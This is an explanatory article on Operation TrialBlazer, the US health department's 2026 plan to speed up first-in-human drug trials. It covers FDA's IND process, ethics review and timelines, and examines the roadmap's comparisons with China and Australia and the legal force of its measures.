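# Operation TrialBlazer, the US health department's plan to speed up clinical trials

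## How a drug reaches its first human trial in the United States

Operation TrialBlazer is a programme of reforms that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched on 22 June 2026. It is meant to shorten the path from a promising drug candidate to the first test in people, and to keep early trials in the United States as China and Australia attract more of them. The department's roadmap, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), covers steps its agencies had already taken and others they were only considering.

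Five parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have a role in Operation TrialBlazer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and decides whether a trial of an unapproved drug may go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the country's medical research and supports networks of hospitals that run trials. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds new technology, including computer models that predict whether a drug will be safe in people. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards that certified electronic health records must meet. The Office of Inspector General polices fraud and abuse in the department's programmes, so it has an interest in payments connected with trials.

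Most of the reforms affect a stage of the path to a first trial. Suppose, for example, that a small company has invented a tablet for a chronic lung disease. The tablet works in mice, but no person has taken it yet. The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it starts the trial and is responsible for it. It can hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to take over some or all of its duties.

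*Investigational New Drug Application*, part of the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, divides the testing of a new drug in people into three phases that can overlap. Phase 1 includes the first human doses and usually involves 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers use it to learn what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they test whether the drug works against a particular disease, in at most several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write its label for doctors.

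### Animal studies, a trial batch and one meeting

Before testing a drug in people, the company has to find out what it does in cells and in animals. These nonclinical studies cover how the drug acts, how the body absorbs and clears it, and what harm it does at different doses. The amount of testing needed depends on the planned trial. Giving 20 people one tablet each requires less testing than treating them for six months. The company itself has to conclude that the trial would be reasonably safe, because FDA does not sign off on this stage. The company must later tell FDA who reached that conclusion and what their qualifications are.

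The company also has to make the tablets, or pay someone to. It must tell FDA what is in them, who made them and how, and what tests show that each batch has the right identity, strength and purity. This part of the file is called chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC). The tablets have to stay stable for as long as the trial lasts, so a very short trial needs only limited stability data. FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of clinical testing, since the recipe will probably change before then.

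Karim Mikhail describes the usual order of the work in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, which FDA published in the summer of 2026, when he was acting director of its centre for biological medicines. The animal data come first, the manufacturing data follow as the company learns more about its product, and the trial protocol comes last because it draws on both.

Before filing its investigational new drug (IND) application, the company can ask FDA for an optional pre-IND meeting. FDA says the packet that the company sends ahead should include an outline of the trial, the early toxicology results, an argument that the planned doses leave a margin of safety, and a short account of how the drug will be made. FDA's reviewing division should hold the meeting within 60 days of receiving the request, according to slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2024).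 FDA's advice is not binding, and the agency can change its opinion if relevant new information turns up before the company files. Mikhail complains that this one meeting has to settle questions about toxicology, manufacturing and trial design, which it rarely can for a complex product.

*An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, an October 2026 column by Nguyen, places the meeting at the point where the application is nearly complete. That seems inconsistent with HHS's figure of 380 days, on average, between the meeting request and the filing. Even after a full 60-day wait for the meeting, about 320 days would remain, which is a long time to finish a nearly complete application.

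### The application and the 30-day clock

The company then files its Investigational New Drug application, or IND. This is legally a request for an exemption from the rule that a drug needs FDA's approval before a company may ship it for sale. Once the IND is in effect, the company may ship the unapproved drug for use in a trial.

The file contains the nonclinical and manufacturing data, a plan for the coming year, a summary of the drug's known effects for the doctors who will give it (the investigator's brochure), and a protocol for each study. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, with detail required only where safety depends on it, such as how the doctors will monitor vital signs and blood chemistry. The sponsor also promises on the cover sheet not to start any of the studies until the IND is in effect.

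FDA has 30 days to review the IND after receiving it. If FDA does not order a stop in that time, the IND takes effect without formal approval. FDA can also let the trial go ahead sooner. For a Phase 1 trial, reviewers concentrate on the safety and rights of the participants. The review covers scientific quality only in Phases 2 and 3.

FDA can order a trial to stop, which is called a clinical hold, during the 30 days or at any later time. For a Phase 1 trial, the main grounds are an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, investigators who lack the right training, a misleading or incomplete brochure, and too little information for FDA to judge the risks. FDA can also place a hold on certain trials in life-threatening disease if they exclude men or women because they could have children. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also impose a hold if the trial plan clearly cannot meet its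 own objectives.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of what goes wrong. The lung tablet might contain impurities that the company has not identified well enough to assess their hazard. Its animal studies might not support the dose or length of treatment that the protocol proposes. Or the tablet might be a kind of drug that can cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, and the protocol might have every volunteer take it at the same time instead of waiting to see whether the first one falls ill.

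The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug normally decides whether to impose a hold. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, FDA can order the hold by telephone, but it must send a written explanation within 30 days. While a proposed or running trial is on hold, nobody may start taking the drug in it, and participants already taking it should stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

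To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must answer every deficiency in writing, and FDA then has 30 days to reply. Unlike with the original deadline, the trial can't proceed just because FDA misses this one. It must wait until FDA tells the sponsor that the hold is over. A sponsor who thinks the hold is wrong can ask FDA to reconsider. If every trial under the IND stays on hold for a year, FDA may declare the IND inactive.

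So sponsors have good reason to fear a hold, and Mikhail thinks this fear slows them down well before they file. Companies that are unsure what FDA wants submit more data than it needs, and generating the extra data takes time.

### The ethics board, the hospital and the volunteer

Even with an IND in effect, the company cannot dose anyone until an Institutional Review Board (IRB) approves the trial. IRBs are committees that protect the rights and safety of people in research. Some are part of universities and health systems, while others are independent organisations, including commercial ones. An IRB can approve a protocol, demand changes or reject it. FDA cannot give this approval on the board's behalf, and a trial on FDA hold cannot go ahead even if the board has approved it.

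Much of the argument about delay is over when this review happens. Nguyen writes that most IRB reviews take place after FDA has cleared the IND, while HHS says only that some boards wait for the IND to take effect before they look at the protocol. Neither gives a count. When a sponsor adds a new protocol to an IND that is already in effect, federal rules expressly let it go to FDA and the IRB in either order, so in that case, at least, waiting for FDA first is a matter of habit. FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a request for public comment, proposes to test whether ethics review and site contracting could run alongside the preparation and review of the IND.

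The company negotiates the contract with each hospital or clinic that will take part. They have to agree on a budget, which HHS says takes from a couple of weeks to several months. Staff need training before the site can open. The industry calls the whole process site activation. Tufts CSDD (2017), a drug development research centre at Tufts University, surveyed drug companies and CROs and found that about 11% of sites never activate. Roughly half of the respondents gave budgets and contracts as the main reason.

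Once a site is open, its investigator (the doctor in charge of the trial there) looks for people who meet the protocol's criteria and explains the risks to them. The volunteer makes the final decision and takes the tablet only after agreeing to join.

### How long it takes

HHS gives a figure for each of the three main stages. The first, from requesting a pre-IND meeting to filing the IND, takes 380 days on average, including a wait of up to 60 days for the meeting. FDA's review then takes 30 days. IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months, or about 395 days, before the first patient enrols. If that last stage takes the full 13 months, the total is about 805 days, or a little over two years and two months. FDA's formal review accounts for about 4% of that time.

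These numbers should not strictly be added, because the 380 days are an average and the 13 months are a maximum from a different source. Their sum is neither a typical time nor a worst case. HHS names no source for the average, and the fastest and slowest cases behind it are almost 700 days apart. Some of the steps also overlap, since a company can look for hospitals and start on contracts while it is still writing its IND.

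HHS's source for the 13 months is the journal article on the Tufts survey, *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions* (2018), but its abstract gives an average of only 5 to 6 months for the whole start-up process. The centre's fuller report gives averages of 25.7 weeks for sites that a company has worked with before and 35.6 weeks for new ones. Times vary widely. For new sites the standard deviation is about half the mean, so 13 months is a little more than one standard deviation above the average. Many trials may well take that long, but it is not typical.

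The survey is an imperfect measure. Morgan (2018) explains in *Molasses in Study Startup Efficiencies* that it counts time from when the company begins looking for sites, which can be well before FDA clears the IND. The times are the respondents' own estimates, and the survey was not limited to first-in-human trials. goBalto, which sells technology for trial start-up and employed Morgan as head of marketing, funded the survey. Still, the averages show how much the total time depends on which figure is used for the last stage.

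| Stretch | With HHS's maximum | With the Tufts average, familiar sites | With the Tufts average, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting request to IND filing | 380 days | 380 days | 380 days |
| FDA's review | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Ethics approval, contracts and site start-up | 395 days | 180 days | 249 days |
| Total | 805 days | 590 days | 659 days |
| Share of FDA's review | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

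The total moves by as much as seven months. The share of FDA's formal review hardly moves, and it is small in every column. If FDA cleared every IND on the day it arrived, the lung tablet would reach its first volunteer one month earlier. Chew and Hauke (2026), in *Beyond The IND Clock*, a lawyer and a regulatory adviser, make the same point when they write that the 30-day clock is rarely what sponsors are waiting for. (They take their timeline from HHS's roadmap, so this is a reading of the same numbers and not a second measurement.)

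FDA accounts for more than 4% of the time, because sponsors also wait for the agency to hold the pre-IND meeting. Counting all 60 days of that wait brings FDA's share to 90 days, which is 11% of the longest total and 15% of the shortest. FDA's influence on the rest of the 380 days is harder to measure. HHS blames much of the delay at this stage on sponsors who misunderstand the requirements and run studies they do not need. That may be right, but HHS does not say how much of the 380 days is spent on unnecessary work, and some of it goes to toxicology and manufacturing that any careful sponsor would have to do.

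## 2015 to 2025: Early trials grow in China and Australia

In its roadmap, HHS compares the US path to a clinical trial with those in Australia and China. In Australia, an ethics committee does most of the checking before a trial. China has spent a decade speeding up a regulator that used to be among the slowest in the world. HHS concludes that the US path too often takes years where the others take months. It takes most of its numbers from other people's reports and slightly misinterprets several of them.

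### China's deadline for objections

Before 2015, a company could wait more than a year for permission to test a new drug in China, and the regulator had no deadline for answering. In 2015, the State Council, China's cabinet, began an overhaul. NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) identifies a 2018 rule as one of the most important changes. (NSCEB is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created.) The rule lets a trial begin if the drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not object within a set period.

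FDA works on the same principle but has a shorter limit of 30 calendar days. The Chinese limit is 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, and the average review takes about 50 working days, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), an official explanation of the current rules. An ordinary Chinese application therefore spends more than twice as long with the regulator as an American one, although HHS calls the two countries' reviews comparable.

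The comparison works better for a new fast path, which the Chinese regulator piloted in July 2024 and adopted in 2025. It cuts the limit to 30 working days, or about six weeks. It is open to drugs the state has prioritized, certain medicines for children and rare diseases, and drugs in worldwide development. If the trial is in Phase 3, a Chinese investigator has to lead or co-lead it.

Companies on the fast path do more of the work before they apply. The Shanghai Medical Products Administration's plan for its version of the pilot required applications to include the ethics committee's opinion and the hospital's contract review, or receipts showing that the committee and the hospital had the documents. American sponsors often leave both steps until after the FDA's review.

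The roadmap also wrongly states that China makes applicants commit to starting their trial within 12 weeks of submitting the application. The commitment applies only to the fast path, according to HHS's own source, the explanation from CCFDIE. In the Shanghai plan, the 12 weeks run from approval, not submission, so the limit is about 18 weeks from submission if the review takes its full time. A trial counts as started once the first Chinese participant has signed a consent form.

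Most Chinese trials are slower than that. *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (Wu, 2026) reports from official data that in 2025 about 74% of projects had a first signed consent form within six months of approval, up from 66% the year before.

### Trials that Chinese doctors start

China has a second way to start testing drugs in people, the investigator-initiated trial. A doctor or hospital starts the study for scientific reasons, and no company has to apply to the drug regulator first. HHS says China uses these trials for cell and gene therapies, stem cells and radioligands (drugs that carry radiation to a tumour), and that a drug can enter human testing if a researcher has the interest and the money. In the US, a doctor who wants to test an unapproved drug generally has to file an IND, just as a company would.

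Under regulations that the State Council approved in September 2025, the hospital reviews studies itself, through an academic committee and an ethics committee that must meet official requirements. Once both have reviewed a study, the hospital has five working days to file it with the authorities. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) points out that the draft regulations would have required government approval, while the final text requires only the filing.

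This is fast, but the institution that wants to run the study also judges whether it is safe enough. HHS concedes "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control" but doesn't say what they are. This approach appeals to companies because they can get early evidence that a drug works to show investors and buyers, while avoiding some of the rules for company trials.

China's supervision of ordinary company trials is also hard to judge from outside. In 2024, sponsors made every decision to pause or stop a trial themselves, and the regulator's review centre ordered none, according to Covington's *China's Drug Regulator Releases Report on Clinical Trial Progress in China* (2025). That could mean that Chinese sponsors are careful or that the centre rarely intervenes. China Daily (2026) reported that a revised guideline calls for stronger ethics review and informed consent, so the authorities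 apparently see room for improvement.

### Australia's notification scheme

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor sends its protocol and safety data to a human research ethics committee, which judges the science and the risks as well as the ethics. If the committee and the hospital agree, the sponsor notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the national regulator, which does not evaluate the data before the trial starts. The company with the lung tablet would face one main review in Australia, compared with reviews by both FDA and an IRB in the United States. The drawback is that the scheme relies on the committee, or the experts it consults, to spot problems in the toxicology or the manufacturing.

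HHS says that Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol, with approval taking 21 to 28 days and site activation taking 6 to 12 weeks. Done one after the other, the two steps take 63 to 112 days, so a trial can start within 70 days only if they overlap or both take close to their minimum time.

The figure comes from a 2016 white paper by Novotech, a contract research organization that runs trials in Australia and so has an interest in making the country look fast. It was ten years old when HHS used it. HHS also says Australia has one of the world's highest rates of trials per person, but it doesn't say how many trials Australia runs or whether the number is growing. Its evidence that Australia is taking early trials from the United States is weak.

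### How many trials, and whose

HHS and FDA both state that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the US share in 2021, the earliest date any source gives. Li Ning, a chief physician at China's National Cancer Center whom Wu cites, says this happened in 2025. BioCentury's *U.S. still top spot for Phase I trials* (2026) puts the United States ahead in trials started from 2021 to 2025 as a whole. However, BioCentury used ClinicalTrials.gov, where registration is mandatory for trials in the United States but voluntary for those in other countries, as Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials* notes. BioCentury's count therefore probably misses some Chinese trials, and China may well be ahead by now.

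The roadmap's other count is less reliable. It says that China registered over 7,100 trials in 2024, or 39% of the world total, and cites the Commission. The Commission's staff paper of December 2025 gives the 7,100 figure without the percentage and cites Axios' *China's biotech boom leaves U.S. playing catch-up* (2025), which doesn't give the percentage either. Axios attributes the 7,100 figure to a World Health Organization (WHO) platform that pools national registries, and gives about 6,000 trials for the United States.

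KrASIA's *China leads in global clinical trials* gives the same 7,100 but a share of 30%. The 39% appears in the heading of Citeline's *China Dominates APAC's Emergence As Global Trials Hub*, where it refers to trial starts in 2023 and may describe the whole Asia-Pacific region. HHS may have combined two unrelated numbers.

The 39% cannot be a share of all trials on the WHO platform, because 7,100 trials would then imply a world total of only about 18,200. WHO's Western Pacific region alone, which includes China and Japan, had 27,172 trials for 2024 as of June 2025, and 32,498 a year later after late registrations (WHO, 2026). The 7,100 is also not a full count for China. *Registered clinical trial trends evolved differently in East Asia*, a study of registries, reports 16,612 Chinese trials in 2023.

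Which country leads depends on which studies are counted. The WHO platform includes observational studies, in which researchers follow people without giving them a treatment. L.E.K. Consulting (2025) counted only company trials. It found 2,694 starts in China in 2024 and put China's volume at about 80% of the American level. The data firm GlobalData looked only at innovative drugs.

| What is counted | China | United States | Source |
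|---|---|---|---|
| All registered trials, 2023 | 16,612 | 9,100 | *Registered clinical trial trends evolved differently in East Asia* |
| Trials in HHS's figure, 2024 | over 7,100 | about 6,000 | Axios |
| Company trials started, 2024 | 2,694 | about 3,400 (from the ratio of 0.8) | L.E.K. Consulting |
| Share of the world's innovative drug trials, 2024 | 30% | 33% | GlobalData |

China is far ahead of the United States in early trials if hospital research is included. But in commercial drug trials, TrialBlazer's main focus, the United States was still slightly ahead in 2024.

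A Georgetown University study found that the US share of early drug programmes fell from 48% in 2015 to about 37% in 2024, while China's rose from 8% to over 32%, according to a news story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The number of American programmes may still have grown, because a rise of more than about 30% in the world total would outweigh the fall in share.

There are signs of a real decline, though. L.E.K. Consulting counted 1,434 trial starts in China in 2019 and estimates that this was about a third of the US volume. This implies that American company trials fell from about 4,300 to 3,400 in five years, a drop of roughly a fifth, though the ratios are rounded. The registry study also found some recent decline in every country it covered except China. But these counts cover all phases. To support its argument, HHS would need a count of Phase 1 trials in the United States,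 which it does not give.

Even if American trials are declining, they have not necessarily moved to China. Multinational companies ran only 14.3% of the trials in China in 2024, according to NSCEB, which acknowledges that the reforms still mostly benefit Chinese firms. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (June 2026) says that many US-based drug companies now go to China for their first human trials, but it gives no number.

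### Speeds that measure different things

HHS says that Chinese companies now get from early discovery to an IND 50% to 70% faster than the rest of the world, following reforms in 2015 and September 2025. The later reform can hardly have contributed, because it was nine months old when the roadmap came out, and even in China a drug usually takes longer than that to get from discovery to a trial.

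One of HHS's two sources is an article by the consultancy McKinsey. The other is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) on a different subject. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) studies why Chinese drug trials multiplied, and its abstract has no figure for speed.

Mikhail writes that Phase 1 trials finish in nine months in China but may take up to two years in the United States. He gives no source, and he compares what looks like an American maximum with an unqualified Chinese figure. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, reports that Chinese trials can begin within 18 months of a molecule's discovery. Both figures could be true, because Mikhail's covers the trial itself and Gardner's covers the work before it.

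| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, under 70 days | Final protocol submitted | Trial begins | Novotech's 2016 white paper, through HHS |
| China's fast path, 12 weeks | Regulator approves | First consent form signed | Shanghai Medical Products Administration |
| China, 18 months | Molecule discovered | Trial begins | Gardner |
| China, 9 months; United States, up to 2 years | Phase 1 begins | Phase 1 ends | Mikhail |
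| United States, 380 days on average | Pre-IND meeting requested | IND filed | HHS |

Only Mikhail's figures cover the same interval in two countries, and they have no source. China is probably faster, since many people in the industry say so, but nobody cited here has measured the difference from the same starting point.

### What $137 billion and 35% mean

Global companies almost certainly spent less on licences for Chinese drugs in 2025 than the "over $137 billion" reported in the roadmap. A buyer normally pays part of the price upfront, and owes further sums only if the drug passes agreed milestones and royalties only if it sells. Totals in the press usually add up the most that each deal could pay.

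The 2025 total looks like one of these. *China Accelerates Innovative Drug Approvals to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives a "total disclosed deal value" of $84.5 billion for the year to the end of August, roughly on pace for $137 billion by December.

A deal's stated value can be much larger than the cash paid upfront. In May 2025 Pfizer licensed a cancer drug from the Chinese company 3SBio. BioWorld put the deal at up to $6.15 billion, but Fierce Biotech's *China proposes shorter clinical trial reviews in efforts to accelerate drug development* (2025) reported an upfront payment of $1.25 billion, about a fifth of that. If every deal in 2025 had the same split, buyers would have paid about $28 billion upfront, though this is only an illustration because one very large deal is a poor guide to the others. FDA's statement that 11 large companies spent over $150 billion on early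 Chinese drugs from 2020 to 2025 may also reflect the stated value of deals rather than cash paid.

About 31% of the molecules that large drug companies licensed from outside in 2024 came from China, up from 3% in 2015, according to Fierce Biotech. This growth has had a mixed effect on American trials. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* describes how Chinese firms often run a cheap Phase 1 at home and then sell the drug to a Western company that runs the expensive US trials. In such cases, the United States loses the early trial but may gain a later one.

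HHS and the Commission also repeat a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley that Chinese companies' drugs will account for 35% of FDA approvals by 2040 if current trends continue. The projection concerns where drugs come from, but a Chinese drug can still have most of its trials in America, and FDA gives companies a reason to run them there. In 2022 FDA rejected sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trials took place only in China, because it doubted that the results would hold for American patients.

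### Why China grew

HHS and the Commission give regulation much of the credit, and the timing fits, since the growth followed the reforms of 2015 and 2018. But in the working paper that HHS cites for speed, Barwick and colleagues concluded that a reform of health insurance was the main driver. They used data on publications, trials, drug sales and government policies. From 2016 the Chinese government offered drug companies a place on the national insurance list in return for lower prices. Revenue from cancer drugs rose by 500%, according to a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, and companies had a much stronger reason to develop new ones.

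The economists attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to the insurance reform. As evidence, they show that trials grew most in the diseases the reform affected most. They attribute another 24% to advances in Chinese science and the arrival of trained people from the United States, and only a little to other government policies.

This is the most careful evidence on the question, but it does not rule out regulation as a cause. The breakdown covers only cancer and leaves about a third of the growth to other causes. Comparing diseases also works well for detecting an insurance reform that helped with some more than others, but poorly for detecting a faster regulator, which would help with all of them at once.

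China's low costs and plentiful patients also matter. Phase 1 studies there cost about a third of what they cost in the United States and recruit within weeks, Groenewegen Lau (2025) told a congressional commission on relations with China. But China had both advantages long before 2015, so they cannot explain the timing alone. Groenewegen Lau gives a more plausible explanation, which is that companies could use these advantages once China had adopted international standards for trials.

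As evidence of state investment, the Commission cites government guidance funds, which mix public and private money and have put almost $1 trillion over a decade into strategic technologies in biotechnology and many other industries. Its main case study is 3SBio, which received government grants. A 3SBio subsidiary also helped to pay for a provincial fund before the province selected it for investment, though the Commission admits that official reports do not explicitly link the contribution to the selection. SCCEI reports that industrial policies such as the Made in China 2025 plan had a negligible effect on trials.

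Private investment doesn't explain the latest growth either. Venture investment in Chinese drug companies fell from $11.7 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026), while the number of company trials kept rising. Some of the licensing boom may even be a sign of weakness, if firms that can't find investors sell the rights to their drugs early.

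In a summary for VoxDev, the economists report that Chinese companies account for 88% of the increase in private-sector trials in China since 2015, while multinationals' pipelines stayed fairly flat. This is more consistent with China developing its own industry, which then competed with the American one for buyers and investors, than with American trials moving to China.

HHS could help American start-ups compete by shortening the route to the first dose. That would not address the insurance reform, but the United States has little to copy there because it already has the market that NSCEB says overwhelmingly finances the industry.

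### Three years to act

The Commission warned in April 2025 that the United States had three years to act or risk losing its lead in biotechnology to China. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* quotes the Commission as calling that loss "a setback from which we may never recover". HHS repeats the warning in softer terms, describing a window of "years, not decades". By December 2025 the Commission's staff thought the window was closing far faster than expected.

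Their most striking evidence is that Chinese companies' share of licensing deals with at least $50 million upfront rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in early 2025. Unlike the $137 billion figure, this measure counts only deals with large upfront payments, but it compares a full year with a single quarter. The staff paper does not explain why the deadline should be three years.

US policy also threatens the American lead. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the Commission finished its report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed a quarter of FDA's staff out of government.

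Despite the warning, 70% of the novel drugs of 2025 won approval in the United States before any other country, according to FDA. But FDA probably counted only drugs it had approved, which would leave out any medicine available only in China. Medable, which sells software for clinical trials, gives the United States a narrower lead in first launches worldwide. It puts the American share at 44.4% in 2024 and the Chinese share at 34.6%, up from 25% a year earlier.

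The 70% figure is also a lagging indicator. Drugs usually spend years in trials before approval, so most drugs that FDA approved in 2025 were first tested in humans well before that year, when China ran far fewer first-in-human trials.

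## June 2026: The launch, the roadmap and its legal force

When HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, FDA had an acting commissioner and had lost a quarter of its staff in cuts that BioCentury reported in 2025. It is unclear how many of those who left had reviewed INDs, or how many FDA had replaced by summer 2026.

### FDA before the launch

Marty Makary, a cancer surgeon from Johns Hopkins University, resigned on 12 May 2026 after leading the FDA for just over a year. Reports that President Trump had approved a plan to fire him had appeared days earlier, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigns* (2026). Trump called him "a great doctor" who "was having some difficulty", as quoted in Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). Many senior career officials had already left, which Medical Economics' *FDA leadership in flux*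 (2026) links to leaks, bad press and reported dysfunction inside the agency.

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run FDA's food programme, took over as acting commissioner. According to FDA's biography of him, he had also advised HHS on the agency since February. HealthDay called him an unusual choice because commissioners typically have medical training. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Swaps Top Drug and Vaccine Regulators in Staff Overhaul* (2026) reported that the administration also replaced the officials in charge of drugs and vaccines within days of his taking over. So the two centres that review INDs for new medicines both had new leaders about five weeks before the launch.

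The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration moves to increase early-stage clinical trials in boost to drugmakers* describes a "year of tumult" at the health agencies that slowed approvals and frustrated the industry. Roderick Wong, who manages the biotech hedge fund RTW Investments, told HealthDay that Makary had creative ideas for speeding up drug development, but he also blamed Makary for "poor" leadership of the biologics centre and for failing to keep anyone in charge of the drug centre.

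These complaints are about approvals and management. They don't show that starting a first-in-human trial had become harder, which is the problem TrialBlazer is supposed to solve.

### The launch on 22 June

HHS announced the programme as the biotech industry gathered in San Diego for its annual convention. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. held a roundtable with outside organisations. Diamantas and Jay Bhattacharya, then both director of NIH and acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, briefed journalists by telephone.

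In the HHS press release, Kennedy blamed the government: "We have built a system that drives too much clinical research overseas." In a Fox News opinion article the same day, he argued that the government had the power to remove the barriers. Diamantas told journalists that a growing share of Phase 1 trials was moving overseas and that this delayed opportunities for American patients.

Concern about trials moving abroad predates China's boom. In 2010, five years before China began its overhaul, HHS reported that more than half of clinical trial sites were outside the United States and that 80% of applications to market a drug contained data from foreign studies, according to the law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

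Much of the work also predated the launch. The roadmap includes three draft guidances on reducing animal studies that FDA had published between December 2025 and May 2026, and ARPA-H already had research programmes under way. Makary had made the case for reform in April, saying that an American company takes about 380 days on average to go from requesting a pre-IND meeting to getting permission for the trial, compared with 220 days in China.

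Makary's comparison is more useful than anything in the roadmap because it covers the same interval in both countries. But HHS and Cooley's account of Makary's remarks give different end points for the 380 days, so at least one must be slightly wrong. HHS ends the period at the filing of the IND, while Cooley's account ends it at FDA's go-ahead, which normally comes up to 30 days later.

The main promise at the launch was that FDA's changes would save six to 12 months. Diamantas told journalists that the time would come off "phase 1 timelines", but HHS explains in the roadmap that it would come from sponsors doing less work before they file. If every sponsor saved six months, the American average would fall from 380 days to about 200, below Makary's figure for China. A saving of 12 months would leave about two weeks. That is realistic only for companies much slower than average, or for work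 that companies do before they ask for the meeting. HHS does say "up to", so it may have had the slowest companies in mind.

### Six aims and no deadlines

The roadmap has six aims:

1. modernise regulatory requirements and processes
2. make FDA and the other agencies more transparent to the companies they regulate
3. encourage more efficient practices
4. spend federal money on trials that are well designed and large enough to give an answer
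5. make better use of existing data and technology
6. make it easier for patients to join trials and for clinicians to help run them

HHS then describes each agency's plans, without saying which action serves which aim. FDA's plans fill about half of the roadmap's 20 pages. The Office of Inspector General has no section, though it published one of the more concrete documents that day. Kennedy's article also lists the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the big public insurance programmes, among the agencies launching the effort, but the roadmap mentions it only as a partner that FDA intends to work with.

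HHS sets no deadlines for its remaining steps. It also gives no target for the number of early trials it wants to keep or win back, so there is no agreed way to tell whether the programme has worked.

### What was binding on the day

HHS describes four measures, only one of which is already in place. FDA "has launched" a contact centre and "plans to" build a tracker for changes to trial protocols. It "is considering" a rule on ethics review, and ONC "could propose" one on health records.

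The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded in an analysis for clients that most of the package consisted of proposals, draft guidance, requests for information (RFIs) and voluntary pilots. The table is based on that analysis and the roadmap's wording.

| Agency | Action | Legal type at launch | What must happen before it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Web page on the manufacturing data needed for Phase 1 | Published explanation of existing requirements | FDA would have to change the regulation itself |
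| FDA | Contact centre for questions about Phase 1 | Advice service | It cannot bind anyone |
| FDA | Documents on animal studies, dose selection, master protocols and evidence for approval | Draft guidance | Guidance does not bind even in its final form |
| FDA | Expedited IND Pilot | RFI about a voluntary pilot | FDA must open the pilot, whose terms then apply only to those who join |
| FDA | One ethics board for each multi-site trial | Possible rulemaking | FDA must issue a final rule |
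| NIH | Measures of whether a trial is on track | Planned RFI | NIH must publish the RFI and then write the results into its funding terms |
| NIH | New application form and an updated policy on safety monitoring | Planned funding policy | NIH must adopt them, and they then apply to research it funds |
| ARPA-H | Programmes on safety prediction, genetic medicines and manufacturing | Research funding | Only the teams that accept the money take on duties |
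| ONC | Link between health records and the ClinicalTrials.gov register | Possible rulemaking | ONC must propose and finalise a rule, which would apply first to makers of records software |
| Office of Inspector General | Payments to people who join trials | RFI | The office must propose and finalise a change to its regulations |

None of these actions gave a company, hospital or ethics board a new legal duty on 22 June. The company with the lung tablet could have filed its IND the next day under the same rules as the week before.

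### What HHS can do alone

HHS can explain its existing requirements, answer questions sooner and pay for research without a new rule. If HHS is right that sponsors waste months on studies FDA never wanted, a clear explanation might save much of that time. A web page would then work better than a regulation, which takes years to write.

A company can't hold FDA to advice on a web page. If the lung company follows the advice and files stability data covering only the length of its trial, a reviewer can still decide that the file contains too little information and order a clinical hold. Companies that already send extra data for fear of a hold will probably keep doing so until they see FDA accept less from others. How much the explanations help depends on whether individual reviewers follow them, and HHS has not described how it will check.

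FDA can also run the pilot under its existing powers, because the pilot does not change the law. Sponsors would get outside advice and earlier feedback while preparing their INDs, but they would still have to file them, and FDA could still stop a trial.

### What needs a rule

To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and then publish a final rule, which can take years. In September 2022, FDA proposed requiring a single IRB for most multi-site trials. Almost four years later, HHS wrote in the roadmap that FDA "is considering rulemaking" on the same subject. Ropes & Gray takes this to mean that FDA will continue with the 2022 proposal, on which the public has already had a chance to comment, but the roadmap's wording does not commit FDA to doing so.

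A rule matters most for payments to participants. Sponsors worry that paying a Medicare patient's travel or childcare costs could break the federal anti-kickback law, which carries criminal penalties. The inspector general could publish informal guidance on which payments it considers acceptable, but Ropes & Gray points out that it would only indicate how the office intends to enforce the law. To give sponsors firm legal protection, the office would have to write a safe harbour (a category of payment exempt from the law) into its regulations.

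FDA has promised to examine every IND requirement in regulation and to tell sponsors which data they can defer. If a regulation requires the data outright, FDA would have to amend the regulation. HHS has not named any requirement it wants to repeal.

HHS lacks the authority to remove some of the barriers in the roadmap. For example, participants can owe tax on payments from a trial, and HHS does not write tax law.

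### What needs Congress

Before TrialBlazer, FDA had asked Congress to create an expedited IND pathway for certain Phase 1 trials. The pathway would be optional and would depend on risk. Sponsors who chose it would rely more on existing preclinical evidence and on validated alternatives to the usual tests. FDA told Congress that small companies needed it most because current requirements burden them more.

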